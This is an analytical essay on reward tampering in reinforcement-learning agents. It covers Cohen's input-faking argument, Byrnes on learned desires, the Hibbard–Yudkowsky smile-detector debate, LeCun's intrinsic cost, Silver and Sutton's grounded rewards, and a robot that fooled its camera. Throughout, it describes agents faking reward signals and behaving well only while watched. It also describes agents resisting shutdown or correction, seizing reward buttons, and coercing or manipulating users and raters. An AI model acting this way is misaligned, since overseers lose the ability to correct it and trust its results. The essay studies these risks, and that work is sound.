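The first four lead to the agent using the sheet of paper to fake its input. The last two concern what happens afterwards, when the agent and the people around it want different things done with the camera.

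### Where those assumptions could fail

Cohen describes a case in which the third assumption fails. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards simply, as the result of winning. The rival explanation involves a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result, which makes it so much more complicated that a rational agent wouldn't spend any time testing it. Cohen doesn't expect this to protect agents that work in the physical world, because they need to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the nearby-signal model adds little complexity.

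Designers might try to create the bias on purpose by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. But the agent could then conclude that reward equals whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which fits the new evidence just as well. Each lesson makes the nearby-signal model slightly more complicated. Cohen doesn't know whether enough lessons would make an agent dismiss that model, and he would like people to find out.

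The fourth assumption is less likely to hold for an agent with a short planning horizon because, as the delusion-box arithmetic shows, testing takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine serious trouble from an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward. But he warns that if the agent can break the clock that ends the hour, the relevant question is how long it would need to do that.

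The second assumption doesn't have to hold either, because Cohen has designed an agent, on paper, that violates it. This agent considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result, so it avoids doing anything very new, including the test. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in the field is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident. He gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously capable agent built by people who ignore his argument will violate at least one assumption, and he says he deliberately chose optimistic numbers.

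A further objection is that an agent could think of the test and still have no reason to fake its inputs afterward. In Cohen's account, the agent is unsure of its goal and uses reward as evidence about what it should be trying to do, so a surprising reward matters to it. An agent with a settled goal, such as wanting the world to go well, would interpret the same result differently. It would learn how the camera works from holding up a high number on a sheet of paper, but it would have no reason to hold up more. So the argument applies only to an agent that still takes its goal from its rewards when it runs the test.

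### Why an agent that fakes would guard the fake

If the robot holds up the photograph, the owner will eventually take it away, and the engineers may then patch the program. Once the robot relies on the photograph, its reward depends on whether the owner interferes and no longer on the owner's mood.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that has gained control of its reward mechanism has a reason to preserve itself and acquire power and resources, so that it keeps receiving the maximum reward. They cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the claim that combining control of the reward mechanism with self-preservation and the pursuit of power and resources is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible.

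Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion in 2011. They also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's program. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a simpleton that always does the same thing and receives no reward. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box then receives a reward of 1 on every step while its program survives, and 0 afterwards. An agent whose only goal was to survive would get the same score, so the best behaviour is the same for both. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe to use the box, whether by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

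Such an agent would keep working to reduce even tiny risks to its reward. Suppose it expects a million more steps at a reward of 1, and thinks there is one chance in a million that something will stop it straight away. Reducing that risk to one in ten million raises its expected total by 0.9. The gain is small, but the agent already gets the maximum reward on every step, so it has no better use for its effort. When Cohen's interviewer suggested that an agent might seal itself off with its sheets of paper, Cohen asked what it would do about a comet. People stop taking precautions when the effort outweighs the benefit, but an agent that counts only reward would have no reason to stop unless someone designed it to.

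The same reasoning implies that a weak agent will behave well. Cohen expects people to switch off any agent they catch faking its inputs, so an agent that can't prevent this will get more reward in the long run by not faking where anyone can see. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore poor evidence against his argument.

The incentive is much weaker in agents with more varied needs. People who enjoy horror films, for example, don't fortify their televisions, because films can't feed them and they get tired of watching. Even with a perfectly secure supply of films, they would have to get most of their reward elsewhere. The argument is strongest for an agent that gets all its reward through one channel and whose detector responds just as strongly to repeated inputs.

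### Knowing that something is rewarding and wanting it

All the arguments so far assume that an agent which can predict a reward will pursue it. Brains, and artificial agents with a similar design, may predict a reward without pursuing it, because their world model and value function learn separately. Byrnes illustrates the difference between the two kinds of learning in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your picture of the world but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it makes you want to do it again.

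Suppose the robot's value function gives 0.8 to plans that end with a cheerful owner and 0 to plans that end with a photograph in front of the lens. The robot has never tried the photograph, but its world model correctly predicts that the detector would return 1. The robot still cooks dinner, because its value function rates that plan higher. An agent of the kind that Ring and Orseau describe, knowing the same facts, would choose the photograph because it compares the detector's predicted output of 1 with 0.8.

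In an earlier essay, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes thinks that an agent that wanted people to flourish would not alter itself to believe falsely that they were flourishing. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, for example, Byrnes wouldn't make himself believe that a paper circle taped to his ceiling was the moon. He would judge that plan by his current values, which concern the real moon.

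The robot example was generous, however, in setting the photograph's value at 0. During the robot's first months, a cheerful owner and an image of a smile nearly always appeared together, so both predicted reward about equally well. The value function could have learned to assign a high value to the image. The robot would then rate the photograph highly the first time it thought of it, without needing to experiment. Byrnes's essay raises the same difficulty about identifying a concept inside a trained system. Activity that seems to represent human flourishing might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps in a video.

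Even a value function that starts in the right place may not stay there. Let *v* be the value of having a photograph in front of the lens, and suppose that after each experience with reward *r* the robot adjusts it by a fifth of the error:

*v* ← *v* + 0.2(*r* − *v*)

When the visiting child who likes to tease the robot holds up the photograph, the detector returns 1 and *v* rises from 0 to 0.2. The second time, it rises to 0.36. After the eighth time it is about 0.83, which is more than the 0.8 for a cheerful owner, so the robot now prefers the photograph. Real value functions don't store a separate number for each trick. A real robot might therefore need many more exposures, or fewer if it had already learned to like something similar, but the value it gives the photograph would still rise.

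Byrnes regards this as the normal result of letting such an agent learn. Its desires come to match the reward function more and more closely, including the parts that its designers got wrong. One could stop updating the desires at some point, but he thinks that switching off all updates after a set time is too crude and that more selective versions have their own problems. An agent that stops too early may keep desires that are vague or mistaken.

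### Refusing the drug

An agent that understands this process can prevent it from starting. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he knows that smoking might feel good and make him want more, and he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that the agent avoids certain situations on purpose so that they can't change what it wants. The robot could do the same by leaving the room whenever the child picks up the photograph.

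Some people choose to reduce the reward they can get. The drug naltrexone blocks the opioid receptors, through which alcohol produces part of its pleasure. People who want to drink less take it so that drinking feels less good. Like a wireheading agent, they interfere with their own reward system, but they do it to lower the reward, which an agent that simply maximised predicted reward would not do.

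Human behaviour doesn't prove that a capable agent would show restraint, though. Plenty of people start smoking even though they know what nicotine does, and many then find that their desires have changed as predicted. The examples of restraint show that foresight and the right existing desires can together stop someone from pursuing a known reward, but not how often they will.

Byrnes points out that an artificial agent might hack into itself and adjust its own learning rate, while a human would need brain surgery to do the equivalent. He expects most capable agents to want to protect their current desires, especially desires about the distant future. For example, a man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project would turn down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail.

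This tendency is strong but has exceptions. People often welcome changes in what they want and describe themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this rationalisation, since we have no choice about growing older. Still, he takes it as evidence that even a smart and self-aware agent might accept some changes to its desires. A robot that didn't mind its tastes changing might let the child carry on.

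### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects more fundamentally to the idea that the agent would want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so training on reward needn't produce an agent that wants it. A host of Hear This Idea illustrates this view with a litter of ten dogs. A breeder picks the dog that did best at some task, breeds from it, and repeats this for generations. The dogs get better at the task without learning that a selection process exists, so none of them wants to be selected.

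Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play an endless series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it must use the early rounds of each game to learn what earns points, then pursue them. Good performance over a wide range of tasks requires some observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal, and the agent can tamper with that observation whether or not it is called "reward". Cohen imagines an assistant that has come to care only about hearing its user say things like "perfect, that's great". The assistant could play a recording of such praise into its own microphone even though it has no concept of reward.

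This is a good reply for spoofing. Wanting a cue is enough to lead an agent to fake it, even if the agent doesn't want reward. Turner's argument rules out spoofing only if training makes the agent want the target state itself, which the argument doesn't establish. The argument does weaken the claim that every capable agent must end up tampering, because an agent that happened to develop a desire for the target state could keep that desire.

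The two sides also disagree about how much human behavior shows about artificial agents. Cohen says his opponents rely on the fact that most people don't chase reward for its own sake. He thinks this proves little, because people have innate goals that no reward taught them. He gives the example of attraction to other people, which begins before any experience of sex. His opponents doubt that genes could locate a learned concept in the brain, and he answers that genes evidently do this somehow. Byrnes's account, in which crude detectors train learned predictors, suggests how genes might do this with reward still driving much of the learning. If Byrnes is right, people who refuse drugs are more relevant to artificial agents than Cohen allows.

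*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the question of when training produces reward-seeking into a mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into two kinds. In one kind the system reasons about how to get reward, and in the other it just applies what it knows about the task. The model resembles the equation that biologists use for competing variants in a population. If *z* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, *a* is their success rate and *b* is the success rate of the rest, then in its simplest form that equation says

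d*z*/d*t* = *z*(1 − *z*)(*a* − *b*)

The odds of reward-seeking grow exponentially while *a* is larger than *b*. If reward-seeking starts in one attempt in a thousand, the natural logarithm of its odds has to rise by about 6.9 before it makes up most attempts. If it starts in one in a million, the rise is about 13.8, so a constant advantage would have to last twice as long. Meanwhile, the system gets better at the task by ordinary means, which closes the gap between *a* and *b*. In the model, both kinds of attempt can eventually reach perfect performance, so the outcome depends on which reaches it first.

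With a single task, reward-seeking takes over if it has a head start in skill and the ordinary method improves slowly, or if the system very quickly learns to seek reward effectively. Training on many different tasks tends to favour reward-seeking further, because the habit of asking what the grader wants can carry over between tasks, while skill at one task may be useless in another. In the simulations, a greater variety of tasks can make up for a very small initial share of reward-seeking. When these two quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

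The author calls several assumptions unrealistic, including the sharp division into two kinds of attempt and the rule that skill in one kind never helps the other. Nobody has yet checked whether real training follows these equations, and the author proposes small experiments with language models to test this, though the author reports that reasoning about reward has emerged on its own in real training runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a compatible point with another simple model, in which the strategy a system ends up with can depend on which strategies it happened to try first.

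A reward-seeker in this model might never fake its inputs, because it could decide that doing the job properly is the surest way to get a high score from the grader. But it does treat the source of its reward as something to investigate, which Cohen's argument requires.

### How exploration, foresight and continued learning decide the outcome

A discussion beneath *Physics of RL* distinguishes whether an agent plans ahead from whether it treats the process that grades it as a part of the world that its actions could change. Through trial and error, an agent that doesn't plan ahead can still pick up a habit of faking its inputs, like the robot that stumbles on the photograph.

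Whether such an agent fakes its inputs depends almost entirely on its exploration. Keeping posters and photographs out of the house would protect the detector for a while. This works less well against an agent that plans by predicted reward, because that agent needs only enough experience to learn how cameras work.

Foresight can have the opposite effect in an agent with a learned value function, because the agent can recognise a situation that would change its desires and avoid it. This protects the detector only if the agent's desires already favour the target state and it learned enough about the danger before encountering it. An agent that discovers the photograph early, while its value function is still mostly unformed, has few established desires that would motivate it to resist.

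If the designer stops all learning, the agent can't perform Cohen's test, because it can't change its mind about where its reward comes from. Its desires also stop drifting towards the detector's mistakes. Cohen expects few developers to accept this, because an agent that can't learn on the job is much less useful. Byrnes would let the world model keep learning and restrict only the updates to desires. But an agent with a better world model keeps finding new plans, and its frozen value function has to score plans unlike any it has scored before. If that function gives smiles a slightly higher value than happiness, the agent may eventually find a plan that produces smiles without happiness.

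### Declining to spoof for other reasons

Suppose an engineer leaves a photograph of a smiling face on the kitchen table for a month, and the robot never touches it. The robot may care about its owner's happiness, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity because it has noticed the engineer watching and expects to be switched off if caught with the photograph.

It could also have become attached to something else that used to lead to reward, such as cooking. A robot that loves cooking has a good reason to avoid the photograph, because the photograph might make it lose interest in food. It would have the same reason to avoid an engineer who wanted to correct it, and it would keep cooking for an owner who wasn't hungry. Byrnes makes this point about deliberate incomplete exploration in general. The strategy protects whatever desires the agent already has, which is good for the designer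 if those desires are the intended ones and bad otherwise.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box, which would let it fake its inputs, alone most of the time because the box teaches it little about the world. Its goal doesn't include the owner's happiness, and it might well upset the owner on purpose to learn how the owner reacts.

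## Proposals to hard-wire reward for human smiles, praise and health readings

Researchers have seriously proposed designs only slightly less crude than the household robot and its smile detector. Since 2001 several researchers, two of them Turing Award winners, have suggested rewarding capable agents according to readings of people's faces, praise, heart rates or step counts. Critics described how an agent could fake these readings, and some of the proposers and their allies replied.

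### Happiness in faces, voices and posture

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted very intelligent machines to love people. In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, he suggested that engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the complex machines had been doing. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future human happiness and use those predictions as values.

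Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a euphoric drug would satisfy such a detector, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The AI would appear to work until it could replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight.

The next day Hibbard (2003) replied that Yudkowsky was describing a simple stimulus-response loop, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connected human happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies, he wrote, start by loving their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and their values grow richer as they learn. He himself loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world gave him no reason to drug her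 or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This example is fair, and it fits Byrnes's account of people who turn down a rewarding drug. An artificial agent might behave the same way if its value function had learned to assign high value to real people before the agent thought of the tape recorder.

But the 2001 design also turns predictions of happiness into values. If the machine learns those predictions from the recogniser, it learns to predict the recogniser's output. A machine that knows all about friendship could then also correctly predict that a convincing enough doll would get a high score.

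### Telling faces apart and deciding what counts as a smile

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk that used Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile. If so, a superintelligent AI with this network as its built-in source of value might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

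He illustrated the problem with an old US Army story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

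Hibbard (2006) answered that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build a recogniser that reads faces, voices and posture more accurately than people do and isn't fooled by tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

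Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He explains in *Magical Categories* that any program can tell two images apart by checking whether their pixels differ. Deciding whether a new image counts as a smile is harder because the image alone doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the training set contains three smiles labelled positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. Two rules can both fit these labels but disagree about whether to accept molecular smiley faces. The designer knows which rule is right only because they know what the AI is for.

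He backs this up by counting. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for sorting images can accept or reject each one, so there are far more possible rules than images.

Labels alone don't determine how to classify unlabelled images, as a smaller case shows. An image of four black-and-white pixels can take 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Each newly labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, so ten labels leave 64 that agree with every label. For each of the six unlabelled images, 32 of these rules classify it as a smile and 32 don't.

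Real learning programs favour some of the rules that fit their training data over others, which is why a recogniser trained on a minute fraction of all possible images can do well on new photographs. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that nearly everything depends on those built-in preferences, which may not match the designer's. Hibbard could now add molecular smiley faces to the training set, but the agent can look for examples that nobody has mentioned.

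### A mistaken detector and an agent that knows about the mistake

Much of the confusion comes from both men using "the AI" for the program that scores faces and also for the agent that receives the score. This makes it easy to mix up the claim that the detector wrongly gives a high score when no happy person is present with the claim that the agent knows about this error and exploits it.

Hibbard's charge of contradiction holds only if the detector and the agent are the same thing. If they are separate, the agent can know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person while its detector returns 1. Yudkowsky has made a similar point in reply to another critic. If the agent never confuses smiling faces with happiness, that counts against the proposal, because the agent will keep pursuing the smiling faces that earn its reward.

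Hibbard's promise of a superhuman recogniser is a better argument because it addresses the detector's errors directly. In the 2001 article, though, the recogniser comes from fairly simple machines, and later machines inherit it as an innate value. It may read faces better than people do when it is installed, but the agent keeps learning afterwards.

Replying to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) says the AI doesn't get to inspect its code and return it if the code is wrong, because the AI *is* the code. That is true of a lone classifier, but it doesn't automatically extend to an agent with a separate value function. Such an agent would fill the galaxy with smiley faces only if it had come to value things like them, and Hibbard's happy marriage is an example of how that might not happen.

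Yudkowsky explains why testing might not reveal the problem. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so it is never corrected for making them. By the time it can, its programmers' frowns provide only a handful of negative examples against a vast number of positive ones.

*Magical Categories* also describes a case in which Hibbard's recogniser accepts exactly the expressions that he would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. The recogniser would correctly identify these as human smiles, even though nobody would be happy.

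Hibbard had already revised his plan by 2006. Because the world keeps changing, he thought it safer for the recogniser to keep learning, guided by agreement from the people it currently recognises. Other processes would learn how to behave, rewarded by human happiness. Continued learning could correct some mistakes, such as a failure to recognise a new style of sarcasm. But something still has to detect agreement, and the agent could fake the agreement too. Yudkowsky imagines it mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. Hibbard later moved to the model-based utility functions mentioned earlier.

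### Would a clever AI defer to its programmers?

Richard Loosemore of Wells College took Hibbard's side. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. So if its engineers told it that the smiley-face plan came from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them. To carry on with the plan anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

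This argument works well for an AI that has mistakenly concluded that smiley faces are happy, because knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to revise its beliefs. But spoofing doesn't require that mistake. The household robot could agree that nobody meant to reward it for holding up a photograph and still prefer the photograph, so it would have no false belief to revise.

Loosemore also suggests "checking code", a separate part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to ask before it acts would have to ask the programmers before rewiring them.

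Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different programs in mind. Loosemore's AI needs approval for every action, including any that affects the programmers. Yudkowsky's AI tries to increase the amount of approval it gets, so a programmer's "yes" becomes one more cue that it can produce by other means. Loosemore's version looks safer, but it would still need a reliable way to recognise a real answer from a real programmer, and he doesn't describe one.

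He also objects to the assumption that a capable AI would have one explicit central goal. He expects successful designs to make decisions using a large number of weak constraints, so that no single error could take over. As evidence, he says that some seven billion people already work this way, while no general intelligence of the rigid logical kind exists. Human behaviour supports his case up to a point. People watch films and use artificial sweeteners, but few give up everything else for them.

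### Perceiving joy in nearby humans

Yann LeCun proposed a similar built-in reward in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which outlines a design for a machine that learns and plans. One component, the *intrinsic cost*, calculates how uncomfortable the machine is at each moment. The machine plans to keep this number low over the long run, so a low cost is equivalent to a high reward. A separate learned component, the *critic*, estimates future cost, as a value function estimates future reward. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the machine's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction.

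LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might include physical damage, a low battery, curiosity and, for a legged robot, standing up. Among the social items, interacting with people, receiving praise and perceiving joy in nearby humans would lower the cost, while human pain would raise it. He doesn't say how a program would recognise joy.

Byrnes tried to fill this gap in 2023, warning that he was guessing at what LeCun had in mind. In his version, a robot with a camera and microphone moves about at random while it records video. Paid workers then rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

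1. Is the robot interacting with humans?
2. Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
3. Is the robot in human company?
4. Is a human praising it?
5. Is a human in pain?

The score is a weighted average of the answers, with a negative weight on pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict this score from any frame of video, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes calls this network the "Prosociality Score Model".

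Suppose for simplicity that the engineers weight the questions equally, add the ratings for the first four and subtract the rating for pain. A pleasant family dinner might score 26, with 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they deliriously thank it for continuing. He gives this scene 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 for pain, so it would score 40.

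The drugged patients, like the owner with the drugged tea, may really feel joy, so one could blame those failures on the choice of target. Byrnes's other example is clearly spoofing. The robot happens to see films of happy people and finds them pleasant, because its frozen network responds to a filmed face much as it does to a real one. It starts making its own films, discovers in an editing program that certain changes to the picture's texture raise the score much further, and plays the result on a loop. Like the red rod that Tinbergen's gull chicks preferred to a real beak, the highest-scoring film may not look much like what it imitates.

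Engineers call such inputs *adversarial examples*, meaning inputs altered to make a trained network give the wrong answer. An attacker usually makes them, but here the robot makes them itself by keeping whatever changes increase its reward. Once it learns that people might switch off its film, it has a reason to stop them.

The critic has a similar weakness. It has to score plans unlike any that the robot has tried, and the robot picks the plan that the critic rates highest, so it tends to pick plans that the critic overrates. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve. On average, the critic will overrate the winning plan by about 3.2 standard deviations. Byrnes thinks a robot that can invent new technology will have a huge range of strange plans to choose from.

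A reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input from the machine's perception of the world, not from raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the fixed network harder to fool but would make it much harder to train, because workers would have to label internal patterns that nobody can interpret. For example, if a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of those facts the machine is representing. The machine's perception also keeps learning, so the patterns could change meaning while the fixed network still scores them by their old meanings.

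### Extra modules for LeCun's machine

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, LeCun's architecture. The controller tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from kindness and how much from motives such as saving power or gaining resources. Saving power should usually dominate when the robot decides how to move its arm, and human happiness should usually dominate when it plans its day. If selfish motives have unusually high weight in a plan, the controller makes the robot reconsider at a higher level.

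This addresses another of Byrnes's worries, that drives such as hunger and curiosity would outweigh the social ones. But it wouldn't stop the robot from making films, because the edited film gets its high score from the social part of the intrinsic cost. The controller would therefore record it as a very altruistic plan.

Leventov's other suggestion, which is more relevant to spoofing, is to train further modules to judge the robot's plans by the standards of science, ethics, psychology and other disciplines. The psychology module might reject the film because nobody in the room is any happier. But these modules would also be learned scorers with their own errors, so the robot might find a film that they all score highly. Leventov also considers giving the robot direct readings from people's brains so that it could detect unhappiness from neural activity, but he isn't sure whether that would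 be safe.

He acknowledges that his controller might fail or the robot might tamper with it, that people disagree about the disciplines the modules are supposed to teach, and that he doesn't know whether a module could learn them. He notes that pornography and social media exploit human drives in much the same way, and he expects part of the remedy for machines to come from the incentives around them. A commenter found the proposal too vague to program, and wouldn't know what code to write even if one opinionated person, Alice, had the final word on what counts as good ethics or good physics.

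LeCun still held the general idea in August 2025, when he wrote on LinkedIn that designers should hard-wire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts. A guardrail for empathy still needs some way to detect what a person feels, and Byrnes had to guess at that part.

### Steps, sleep and exam results

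David Silver, who led the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, would rely less on reading faces. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the next generation of AI will learn mostly from its own experience. They criticise the common practice of rewarding an AI when a human expert likes its answer, because the expert judges the answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An AI trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate.

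They would replace these judgements with "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Human reports also count if they describe consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. The many other signals they suggest include profits, energy consumption and "likes".

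Since no single signal covers everything that people want, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output a single reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who asks to get fitter, or use exam results for one who asks to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports gradually change which signals the network uses and how it combines them. The agent thus learns from plentiful measurements, while a small amount of human feedback corrects how they are used.

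Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's wearable tracker can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam score can bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Byrnes also imagines an agent that forces the user to do endless cardio training on pain of death. That agent isn't spoofing the tracker, since the steps are real. The problem is that it is rewarded for steps without regard to anything else.

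Suppose the network divides the day's steps by 10,000, divides the hours of sleep by 8 and adds the two results. A user who walks 4,000 steps and sleeps for six hours gives the agent a reward of 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. If the tracker counts two steps a second on the paint shaker, two hours of shaking add 14,400 steps and raise the reward to 2.59, although the user is no fitter and no longer has the tracker.

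Silver and Sutton's agents would be well placed to think of using a paint shaker to fake a health reading, because they would plan with a world model that predicts how an action will affect the user's heart rate or sleep, and the reward that will follow. Silver and Sutton want to leave expert judgement behind, but an expert who had to approve this plan in advance would reject it.

### What user feedback can correct

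Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong at first. People set goals for each other and change those goals when they notice someone gaming them. The user of the fitness assistant could likewise complain about the missing tracker, and the network would then give less weight to steps. On a DeepMind podcast, Silver applied this to the story of an AI that paves over the world with paperclips. He said that if the AI's overall goal is to support human well-being, the first signs of distress would make it choose a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. In the paper, he and Sutton also write that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

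Byrnes calls the scheme vague and offers an interpretation. In it, a hundred measurements, including the user's weight, a company's profits and its Facebook likes, each have an adjustable coefficient. The user presses a button marked "good" or "bad", and a small learning program inside the reward function adjusts the coefficients to fit this feedback. Byrnes calls the space of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" because, he argues, a capable agent would behave dangerously under any of them.

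His examples support this but don't prove it. They show that steps, sleep and exam results can each go wrong, but not that every mixture of a hundred signals will. For an agent of modest ability, some mixtures would probably work well. User feedback would also catch the paint shaker, since people notice when their tracker is missing.

User feedback would be less likely to catch a subtle trick, such as an agent adding 500 steps to a fitness tracker's count each night while the tracker charges. The user sees a slightly better number in the morning and presses "good". Such feedback discourages only the tricks that users notice. Experiments have already found trained systems that fool human raters.

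The satisfaction report is also a cue that the agent could manipulate. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the other signals only helping it to learn. Byrnes answers that the agent could then score higher by forcing people to give positive feedback, by altering the people, or by exploiting whatever the system uses to measure feedback. This would remain possible even if all the other signals were accurate measurements.

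Silver and Sutton count on correcting a bad reward before it does much harm, and they note that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow the agent's progress. Correction works as long as the agent can't prevent it or hide the need for it.

### Whether developers would have to solve the problem anyway

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay were more hopeful. One argued that a company can't get extreme capabilities from an AI that constantly games its reward, since it would produce impressive but wrong papers and software that passes its tests but doesn't work. Companies would have to fix this to make progress, and the fixes might also help with safety. The commenter added that earlier successes such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, came in games where cheating the reward was hardly possible. In those games, the rules determine who has won,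 and the program has no camera input to fake.

Byrnes replied with the example of an owner who tells an AI to earn a billion dollars honestly and presses a reward button only after checking the bank account and waiting long enough to be sure. Fake results would bring no reward, so an AI that can learn from rare, delayed rewards would do the work until it could seize the button or force the owner to press it. In his view, a company could overcome everyday cheating and make a great deal of money without ever giving the AI a reason to leave the button alone.

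Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly about how many tasks people can check afterwards. A bank balance is easy to check, but Byrnes thinks research on AI safety is not, because experts have spent years convincing one another of incompatible things. The commenter was more optimistic because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But the commenter also thought that waiting for a human to press a button would lose most of the value of automation, so companies would be tempted to replace the human with an automatic measurement, such as a step tracker.

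### Sutton's and Silver's later remarks

Sutton responded to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes replied. That September, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI is exaggerated and stoked by certain organisations and people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His remark about the motives of people who worry has no bearing on whether an agent would use the paint shaker.

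Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company has raised $1.1 billion, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Silver told WIRED that developing the technology in simulations will help with safety because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including those less intelligent than itself.

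Spoofing is easier to detect in a simulation, because the designers can compare the detector's output with the true state of the simulated world. If an agent attaches the user's health tracker to a paint shaker, they can see at once that the tracker is shaking while the user is asleep. But they will find only the tricks that the simulation allows. If the simulated tracker can't come off the user's wrist, no agent can attach it to a paint shaker, and the designers won't learn what the agent would do with a real tracker.

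## Experiments in which trained systems fooled a camera or a human rater

The best-known case of a robot fooling its reward detector happened in a simulation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training agents without writing a reward function by hand. The agent begins by moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and the agent trains on that function. The program then shows the person the clips it is least certain about, and the cycle repeats.

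In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report that people judged less than 1 percent of what their agents did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

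This is possible because a single camera does not record depth. Something at distance *z* from the camera and *x* to one side of its centre line appears in the image at a position proportional to *x*/*z*. Suppose the object is 100 cm away and 10 cm to the left, and the hand is 60 cm away and 6 cm to the left. Both ratios are 0.1, so the hand and the object appear in the same place although they are about 40 cm apart. The hand looks larger than it would beside the object, but a person comparing two short clips could easily miss that.

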